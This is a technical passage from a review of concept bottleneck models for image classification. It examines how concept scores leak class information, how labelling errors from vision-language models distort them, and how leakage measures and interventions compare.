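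Schmalwasser and colleagues estimated the difference without any concept labels for the task by training a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart from the backbone's activations. If the classifier's error rate is $\epsilon$, the estimate is $2(1-2\epsilon)$, which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it never makes a mistake. Across pairs of image sets on Elements, the correlation between the estimate and how much concept error changed between the sets was above 0.9. It was above 0.85 in a similar test with CUB and Broden, a labelled dataset that developers often use to learn concepts.

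A low leakage estimate doesn't guarantee faithful scores, because both sets of images could contain the same misleading pattern. If every red object in both sets is striped, a direction named "red" may also respond to stripes. *Explaining Explainability* calls this "entanglement", and researchers can create such a pattern deliberately with the Elements dataset.

### Systematic labelling errors

The other cause is systematic error in concept labels from a vision-language model. A concept layer can learn errors that follow a pattern in the images, while random errors partly cancel out in training.

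Suppose a model labels 100 photographs for "boat". Fifty show water and 20 of those also show a boat, but the model marks "boat" in all 50. The 30 errors all occur in photographs with water, so a concept layer can fit the labels best by detecting water. If the backbone has an activation that is 1 for water and 0 otherwise, the average product of the error and the activation over the 100 photographs is 0.3.

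For the concept layer to stay faithful, this average has to be zero for every concept and every activation. In other words, the labelling errors must be uncorrelated with the activations. Write $\tilde{c}_k$ for the label given to concept $k$, $c_k$ for its true value and $z_j$ for activation $j$. The condition is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\tilde{c}_k - c_k)\,z_j\right] = 0 \quad \text{for every } k \text{ and } j.$$

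With the usual loss functions, training a linear concept layer ends when the average of (prediction − label) × activation is zero. For the same layer to be the best fit to the true values, the average of (prediction − truth) × activation must also be zero. Subtracting the first average from the second gives the condition above, that the average of (label − truth) × activation is zero. This holds if the labels are perfect, but it can also hold when they contain errors.

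The model trained with 25% random label noise seems to confirm this. It agreed with its noisy labels only 75% of the time but with the true values 98% of the time, so it had learned the concepts and ignored most of the noise. However, if the noise consists of random flips, it doesn't meet the condition exactly, because the average error is +0.25 where a concept is absent and −0.25 where it is present. The average label is 0.25 for absent concepts and 0.75 for present ones, so the concept layer learns less confident scores, but they stay on the correct side of 0.5.

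Real labelling models did much worse. The Label-free CBM trained on CLIP's labels agreed with those labels 79% of the time and with the true values 56%. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that errors from CLIP, DINOv3 and the object detector Grounding DINO all correlated with the backbone's activations. The same was true of the first 50 concepts they examined on CUB, so the problem is not limited to synthetic images. It may be unusually severe on Elements, though, where the researchers suggest Grounding DINO struggled because it had learned from natural images, not geometric shapes on white backgrounds.

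They propose ranking labelling models by the strength of the correlation, where lower is better. By this measure, Grounding DINO was best on Elements at 0.142, followed by CLIP at 0.152 and DINOv3 at 0.155. But ranking them by oracle-head accuracy reverses the order, with accuracies of 0.04, 0.54 and 0.78 respectively. The correlations are too close together to support much of a ranking, and they don't reflect the size of the errors, which Schmalwasser and colleagues measure separately. The models built on these labels also differ in ways other than their labels.

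Associations that CLIP learned in training could plausibly cause systematic errors. *When are Lemons Purple?* (Yamada, Tang and colleagues, 2022) found that CLIP tends to treat its input as an unordered collection of concepts and to fill in whatever seems to be missing. It classifies less accurately when an object and an attribute are strongly associated, such as an eggplant and the colour purple. A concept layer trained on CLIP's scores could learn the same associations.

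### Concepts that stand in for class names

The control can miss a flawed explanation because real concepts often contain information about the classes that random words lack. This is clearest when the concept list includes the class names. A score for "cardinal" will help identify cardinals far more than a score for "pizza", so the gap between real concepts and random words will be large when the concept set is small. The score may even be correct, but "this is a cardinal because it looks like a cardinal" doesn't explain the classification.

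LaBo's developers removed class names from its concepts for this reason. For example, they replaced "orange dahlia" with "flower" in a GPT-3 output stating that the leaves of the orange dahlia are long and narrow. They also deleted any concept that contained all the words of a class name in a different order, such as "a cake made of carrot" for carrot cake.

With 16 training images per class, putting the class names back raised accuracy by an average of only 0.7 points over five datasets. The largest gain was 1.8 points, on photographs of food. This doesn't show that class names are harmless in a control, because LaBo had thousands of concepts for these datasets, and with so many scores the choice of concepts has little effect on accuracy. Class names would probably matter much more in a set of ten or twenty concepts.

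Other developers use similar filters. Wang and Paschke discard every concept that contains a class name, to prevent "data leakage and trivial shortcuts". The filter in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares meanings instead of spellings and removes any concept whose similarity to a class name exceeds 0.85. By contrast, the method in *Discover-then-Name* (2024) selects concepts without information about the classes, so it cannot filter out their names. Its top concepts include "cliffs" for the class "cliff" and "harbor" for the class "harbor".

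These filters don't catch phrases that imply a class without naming it. LaBo's top concepts include "croak" for frogs, "origin in spain" for churros and "first flown in 1985" for the Gulfstream IV aircraft. A photograph can't show any of these. CLIP may still give "croak" a high score for frogs because the word often appears near "frog" in text. The concept would then work as a hidden class label, and the explanation would be false.

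A researcher can check for this with a second control made of facts that are associated with each class but can't be seen in an image, such as where a dish comes from or when an aircraft first flew. If these facts do as well as the visual descriptions, the real concepts' lead over random words could come entirely from their association with the classes.

Class names can distort a comparison in the other direction too. WaffleCLIP's random descriptions improved accuracy because each one was attached to a class name. *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a test in which only one prompt per class contains the name. The others are bare descriptions, such as "crispy brown crust" for apple pie. Random strings should not help in this test, because they no longer provide variations on the class name to average over.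 A description that helps must be related to the class, but it could still name something that isn't visible in the image, such as "croak" for frogs.

### Scores that follow the class

Even a visible, well-chosen concept can act as a class label if its score responds to the class instead of the concept. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP for this, using concepts strongly linked to one class and absent from another. It compared CLIP's average concept scores for three groups of images: the linked class with the concept visible, the linked class without it, and the other class.

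| Dataset | Linked class, concept present | Linked class, concept absent | Other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI (architectural styles) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
| CUB (birds) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet (objects) | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

The failure rate is the proportion of comparisons in which the images without the concept scored higher than those with it. On CUB it was 50%, no better than chance. The average score differed by only 0.03 depending on whether the concept was visible, but fell by almost 3 when the class was changed.

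A head can use scores like these to identify birds, and random words are unlikely to separate the classes as well as the real concepts do. The real concepts could therefore beat random ones by a wide margin even if their scores barely indicate whether the named part is visible. Kazmierczak and colleagues chose concepts with strong links to a class, so the effect may be weaker for other concepts, but developers look for such strong links when they ask a language model to describe each class.

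Human labels can produce the same problem. With the usual majority-vote labels on CUB, a model that recognises the species can get every concept right without detecting any of them in the photograph. Saralajew and colleagues found that these labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A model that matched those annotations exactly would therefore be about 82% accurate by the usual labels, but a joint CBM scored 95%. It must have inferred some concepts from other signs of the species.

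The network that scores each concept from a small patch of the image was used to find where concept scores come from. With the usual labels, the highest-scoring patch was near the correct body part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The head is especially useful for telling species apart, and the model often used it to predict the colour or pattern of other parts. With separate labels for each photograph, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

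They also blurred the body part that a concept describes and measured how much the concept's score fell. In a concept embedding model, which gives the head a vector as well as a score for each concept, blurring the right part lowered the score by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. Blurring a random part of the image lowered it by about half as much. The blurring changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, so it affected the prediction much more than it affected the scores that were supposed to explain it. Saralajew and colleagues also cite a study in which Label-free CBM's concept scores kept 87 to 90% of their value after the relevant region was deleted.

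Shuffling the concept labels would not reveal this problem. A model that uses concepts as species markers should lose much of its accuracy when the labels no longer match the species, whether it relies on the wings or only on the head.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) reports that concept predictors can rely on features outside a concept's region even in datasets without shortcuts. Blurring or masking parts of the image is therefore a useful addition to a random-concept control, at least for concepts with a definite location.

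### Leakage and unfaithful scores

A concept score can be wrong without leaking. For example, a developer might swap the names of two accurate yes-or-no scores. If red and blue objects are equally common in Elements, a score called "red" that reports blue carries no more information about the class than the true value of "red" would. The swap doesn't change the gap between real and random concepts, but an oracle head would confuse red objects with blue ones.

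A score can also leak information while correctly identifying its concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a person is male and encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". Small differences in the score could reveal the team without affecting whether the score correctly identifies young people.

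Schmalwasser and colleagues found that, on Elements, the post-hoc CBM that learned from the task's own images made no concept errors but had a leakage score of 0.56. This score measures how much irrelevant concepts contribute to predictions, and 0 means no leakage. The model that learned from abstract patterns had much less accurate concepts but a lower leakage score, 0.41.

In Elements, the true colour, shape and texture together determine the class, so a set of scores cannot leak class information beyond what the true concepts carry. The oracle heads' failures must therefore mean that the scores do not match their named concepts. An individual score can still leak information about another property, as when a "red" score also depends on shape.

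## What do direct measures of leakage add?

A random-concept control involves training a second classifier, so it gives only indirect evidence about the first. A direct measure compares the first classifier's predicted concept scores with the concepts' true values. This can show how much the classifier leaks, and sometimes through which concept, but it requires concept labels.

### Concept-task and interconcept leakage

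Parisini and colleagues turn the definition of leakage, $I(\hat{C};Y) > I(C;Y)$, into a score between 0 and 1, called concept-task leakage (CTL). For concept $i$,

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \frac{\bigl|\,I(\hat{c}_i;y) - I(c_i;y)\,\bigr|}{H(y)},$$

where $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the class. Interconcept leakage (ICL) makes a similar comparison for each pair of concepts. Write $N(a,b)$ for the information that $a$ and $b$ share, divided by the geometric mean of their uncertainties:

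$$N(a,b) = \frac{I(a;b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}, \qquad \mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \left|N(\hat{c}_i,\hat{c}_j) - N(c_i,c_j)\right|.$$

A model's overall scores are the averages over all concepts and all pairs.

In the earlier toy task, where the class is 1 if at least one of two concepts is present, the true value of the first concept supplies 0.31 of the 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the class. The model's soft score for that concept, which takes three values, supplies all 0.81. So

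$$\mathrm{CTL}_1 = \frac{0.81 - 0.31}{0.81} = 0.62.$$

If the score for the second concept is simply its true value, its CTL is 0 and the model's average is 0.31.

The same leak also raises ICL. The true concepts share no information, but the first score reveals the second concept whenever the first is absent, which provides 0.5 bits of information on average. The two scores have uncertainties of 1.5 bits and 1 bit, so the ICL is $0.5/\sqrt{1.5}$, or about 0.41.

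The absolute value in these formulas can make a score appear to leak when it doesn't. If the first score were pure noise, it would carry no information about the class, but its CTL would still be 0.31/0.81, or 0.38. *CBM-Bench* avoids this by setting negative differences to zero. Neither version reliably detects swapped names, since a score can be wrong without leaking.

### Information beyond the whole concept list

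CTL evaluates one concept at a time, so it can miss information that is present only in a combination of scores. For instance, if a model distinguishes cats from dogs by whether "fur" or "tail" has the higher score, either score alone may predict the animal poorly.

Makonnen and colleagues measure the leak through all the scores together:

$$I(y;\hat{c}\mid c) = H(y\mid c) - H(y\mid \hat{c},c).$$

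A direct measure of leakage is how much the predicted scores add to what the true concept values already reveal about the class. Estimating it takes two classifiers, one trained on the true concepts and the other on the true concepts plus the predicted scores. Each classifier's average $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the correct class, estimates the uncertainty about the class that remains given its inputs. The first average minus the second estimates the leakage.

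In the toy task, the true concepts together determine the class, so this measure is 0 even though the first concept's CTL is 0.62. If the list contained only the first concept, its true value would leave 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the class. The predicted score would remove all of that uncertainty, so the leak would be 0.5 bits.

Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure on artificial data. Some of each example's features determined its true concepts, while others leaked into the predicted scores and also affected the class. Moving features from the second group to the first should reduce leakage, and the leakage estimates fell in nearly every setting. They tested only this trend, not whether the estimates were the right size.

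The estimates were generally higher with 50 concepts than with 200. Makonnen and colleagues suggest that a small concept layer has more potential for leakage. Alternatively, the second classifier may have missed more of the leak with 200 concepts because it had 400 inputs instead of 100. Either way, it is risky to compare this measure, like the real-random gap, between models with different numbers of concepts.

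Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. This happens when the second classifier predicts worse than the first despite having more information. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, gave the most reliable estimates, and random forests the least reliable. A dataset such as CUB would be hard because it has many species and few photographs of each.

### Comparing classifiers instead of estimating information

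*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, which appeared in a journal in 2026, proposes a measure based on F1. F1 is an accuracy score that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The procedure ranks the $k$ concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the class, weakest first. It then trains two linear classifiers on the first $\ell$ concepts, one with predicted scores and one with true values, and subtracts their F1 scores:

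$$\mathrm{gap}_\ell = F_1^{\text{predicted}}(\ell) - F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell), \qquad \mathrm{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max(\mathrm{gap}_\ell, 0).$$

The constant $Z$ is 1 minus the average F1 with true values, so the maximum LEAK is 1. The weakest concepts should predict the class poorly, so a large gap early in the list is a sign of leakage.

The paper gave every method the same human-defined concepts and found very different results across datasets:

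| Model | Shapes3d (synthetic objects) | CelebA (faces) | CUB (birds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM trained on human labels | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| LaBo | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

According to the paper, a model that predicts the class poorly will tend to have a low LEAK, so a low score isn't always a good sign. This applies to VLG-CBM on Shapes3d, where its class F1 was only 0.52, and to LaBo on CUB, where it was 0.27. Poor class prediction doesn't explain the result for Label-free CBM on CUB, whose class F1 of 0.68 almost equalled the ordinary CBM's 0.69. The more likely reason is that the usual CUB labels are majority votes that nearly identify the species, so predicted scores can't identify it much better than the labels do.

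A simpler measure is the accuracy above the best that the true concepts allow. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define it as

$$\Lambda = \max(\text{accuracy of the model} - \text{best accuracy from true concepts},\, 0).$$

In the experiment that used "is a 4" and "is a 5" to tell odd digits from even ones, the model scored 69% and the best possible accuracy from the true concepts was 50%, so $\Lambda$ is 0.19. On real data, nobody knows the best possible accuracy, so researchers have to estimate it by training classifiers on the true concept values. Kalampalikis and colleagues exempt models with a side-channel, an extra path from the image to the head, because these models can legitimately exceed the limit.

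Applied to the toy task, the measures disagree:

| Measure | Both concepts listed | Only the first concept listed |
|---|---|---|
| CTL of the first concept | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Conditional information (bits) | 0 | 0.5 |
| LEAK | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy above the best possible | 0 | 0.25 |

When both concepts are listed, LEAK depends on how they are ranked, which is arbitrary because they correlate equally with the class. LEAK is 1 if the leaking concept ranks first and 0 if it ranks second. When the concept list determines the class, conditional information and accuracy above the optimum are always zero, so they can't detect a score that has drifted from its own concept.

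### Predicting what happens under intervention

Parisini and colleagues regard interventions as the only robust indicator of whether a CBM is interpretable, so they checked their leakage scores, CTL and ICL, against intervention results. On a synthetic dataset of 3D shapes, two soft CBMs had perfect concept and class accuracy, so accuracy could not distinguish them. Their intervention scores, where 0 is best, were 0.000 and 0.674. CTL and ICL both correctly ranked the second model as leakier.

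They then trained soft CBMs with different settings on six datasets and correlated each measure with the intervention score. The comparison included the oracle impurity score (OIS), an older measure of unwanted information about other concepts:

| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular data, weakly correlated concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 2D shapes, weakly correlated concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
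| 3D shapes, weakly correlated concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Tabular data, strongly correlated concepts | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| 2D shapes, strongly correlated concepts | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 3D shapes, strongly correlated concepts | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.70 |

Parisini and colleagues' CTL score systematically outperforms OIS, but their ICL score did worse than OIS on three of the six datasets, contrary to their claim that both scores systematically outperform it. The datasets also have only three to six concepts, so the results may not carry over to models with hundreds.

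The same experiments help explain why models leak. Removing about a third of the concepts increased leakage in all nine comparisons. Using a linear head when the true rule was not linear increased it in seven of nine. Many classifiers tested with random concepts have both a linear head and an incomplete list of concepts.

### A bypass that the scores miss

CTL and ICL measure leakage in the predicted concepts, so they are informative only if the class prediction depends on those concepts. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) found a model that does not meet this condition. Their benchmark consists of pictures of fictional robots whose body parts determine which of two types they belong to. Because the researchers wrote the rule, they know every concept value and can leave out concepts on purpose. In the version below, the concept list covers only six of the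 ten kinds of foot.

They compared a standard CBM with three alternatives. A concept embedding model (CEM) passes a vector for each concept to the head, and a ProbCBM represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors. An energy-based model (ECBM) learns the concepts and the class together from one encoding of the image.

They also ran an intervention in which the "corrections" were the model's own concept predictions, thresholded at 0.5. If the model predicts that a robot has knees, the intervention marks the robot as having knees. The yes-or-no predictions stay the same, so any loss of accuracy must come from replacing the model's internal representation of the concept.

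| Model | CTL | ICL | Change in accuracy from its own answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 |
| CEM | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 |
| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 |

The last column covers only the robots that the procedure selected for intervention, and the leakage scores come from a single training run.

ECBM has almost no leakage by these scores because, until someone intervenes, it predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts. Its accuracy before interventions rose by 8 points when the researchers retrained it without teaching it the concepts. A random-concept control would probably have revealed this reliance on the image, since replacing the concepts would leave the path from the image to the class in place.

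The CBM has a CTL of 0.0523, but this leakage score probably reflects something that the model's head doesn't use. The head learned from true yes-or-no concept values, and giving it the CBM's own thresholded answers instead changed nothing.

Parisini and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with CEMs. As they strengthened the concept supervision, leakage disappeared from the concept probabilities, but the vectors that the head uses carried more information about other concepts. They could not apply CTL to the vectors because the number of dimensions biases estimates of information and a vector is not comparable with a single true value.

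### Interventions on automatically labelled concepts

Skirzyński and colleagues also tested Label-free CBM on the first 25 species in CUB. Its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 44.5% when they replaced all its concept scores with scores representing the true values. The same replacement raised the accuracy of a CBM trained on human annotations from 39.6% to 70.6%. These figures come from one training run, but they suggest that Label-free CBM's high accuracy depends on something other than whether the concepts are present.

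Part of the loss may be an artefact of how the scores were replaced. Label-free CBM has no yes-or-no values, so the researchers set each score to its 5th or 95th percentile in the training data. A head trained on few examples with so many extreme scores at once could fail for that reason alone. On the robots, when the concepts came from a language model, using the classifier's own answers lowered accuracy about as much as using the true ones (7.8 points in both cases), so the damage came from replacing the scores and not from the content of the corrections. Skirzyński and colleagues attribute the damage to the loss of leaked information, which is plausible but hard to separate from the effect of unfamiliar inputs.

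Interventions can also fall short when there is no leakage. With the incomplete list of feet, the standard CBM stayed about 2 points below an ordinary neural network even after perfect corrections, because the corrections couldn't add information about a kind of foot that wasn't on the list.

### Leakage in larger image models

*CBM-Bench* applied CTL to six kinds of CBM on three photographic datasets, and soft CBMs consistently leaked more than hard ones. The difference in class accuracy was greatest on PartImageNet, whose few concepts are all coarse object parts:

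| Classifier on PartImageNet | Class accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Trained on the true concept values | about 12 |
| Hard CBMs | 9–10 |
| Soft CBMs | 71–75 |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 77 |

About 60 percentage points of the soft models' accuracy must come from something other than the true concept values, even though these models predicted the concepts with 98% to 99% accuracy. On this dataset, they could still leak almost all the class information that an ordinary network learns, although *CBM-Bench* suggests that high concept accuracy limits how much a model can leak.

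*CBM-Bench* also combines three problems into an "intervention risk": leakage, concept scores that depend on the wrong part of the image, and true concepts that don't uniquely match one predicted concept. Soft CBMs had higher risk and higher class accuracy. The sum weights the three problems equally, so it is more useful as a summary than as an estimate of how a particular intervention will turn out.

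### The case for some leakage

On a dataset like PartImageNet, a developer who eliminates leakage gets a classifier that is nearly useless. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore distinguishes benign leakage, which has to satisfy two conditions. Divide the representation of each concept into a part $\bar{C}_i$ that an intervention changes and a remainder $R_i$ that it leaves alone. Write $R$ for all the remainders together and $X$ for the image. The conditions are:

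- **Sufficiency:** $I(Y;R\mid C) \approx I(Y;X\mid C)$. The remainders carry all the class information in the image that the listed concepts lack.
- **Localisation:** $I(Y;\bar{C}_i\mid R_i,\hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i})$, where $-i$ means all concepts except $i$. The changeable part adds as much about the class as the true concept does.

In the toy task with only the first concept listed, the remainder would have to carry the missing 0.5 bits. The changeable part would carry the first concept, so correcting that concept would update it without erasing the rest.

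To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures how well the model predicts the class after every concept has been set to its true value:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_y\big(f(g(x\mid C:=c)),\,y\big)\right],$$

where $g$ produces the concept representations and $f$ is the head. This loss targets sufficiency. He conjectures that localisation follows because networks favour simple solutions, and reading a concept where the intervention puts it is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

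He tested the idea on CUB with only 22 concepts, using a hybrid CBM with 500 extra unnamed activations. The hybrid reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained CBM, and predicted the named concepts almost as well as the independent CBM did. Corrections also improved its accuracy. On average, 4.31 of the five largest weights for each species matched between the two heads. Two independent CBMs with different random seeds shared 4.45, while a hybrid trained without the new loss shared only 2.01.

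This is good evidence that leakage and useful interventions can coexist, which Parisini and colleagues' correlations might seem to rule out. It is weaker evidence that the named concepts explain the predictions. The five largest weights may belong to named concepts while 500 smaller weights jointly contribute more, which could explain the additional 26 points of accuracy.

Parisini and colleagues reach the opposite practical conclusion. They advise developers to train several heads on the true concepts first. If even a complex head is inaccurate and no further concepts are available, they say the task is not suited to a concept-based approach. Their example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment may depend on whether the cancer has spread, which the biopsy concepts don't cover. If the score for tumour grade also encodes spread, a clinician who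 corrects the grade also changes the recommendation for a reason unrelated to grade.

Benign leakage is meant to prevent this by keeping the hidden information out of the part that the clinician changes, but the clinician still couldn't check it. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leaked information may become unreliable when the data change, but he treats this as a general problem with neural networks.

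### Choosing between direct measures and random concepts

All four measures need true concept labels for the task's images, but most of the models that researchers test with random concepts exist because such labels are scarce. Treating CLIP's labels as true would be circular for a model that learned from CLIP, since the model and the labels would share errors. An oracle head also requires knowing how the true concept labels relate to the class. A random-concept control needs only the class labels, and so does a test with shuffled concept labels if the method generates the concept labels itself.

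Measured leakage also depends on the choice of labels. On CUB, a model shows little leakage when measured against majority-vote labels, but the same model would appear to leak more if measured against the annotations of individual photographs. The random-word control doesn't depend on this choice, although the real model's accuracy may.

A direct measure requires concept labels, but it examines the trained model itself, and CTL can be broken down by concept. If one score has a CTL of 0.6 and the others are near zero, the developer knows which concept to relabel or threshold. A small real-random gap doesn't identify a particular concept. For a quick check without concept labels, the developer can give the model its own thresholded answers, which tests the original model without retraining.

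CTL needs true values only for the concept being measured, so labelling ten important concepts in a few hundred photographs would be enough for a rough check of those ten. Makonnen and colleagues' conditional measure needs true values for every concept, because any unlabelled concept that helps to identify the class would count as a leak.
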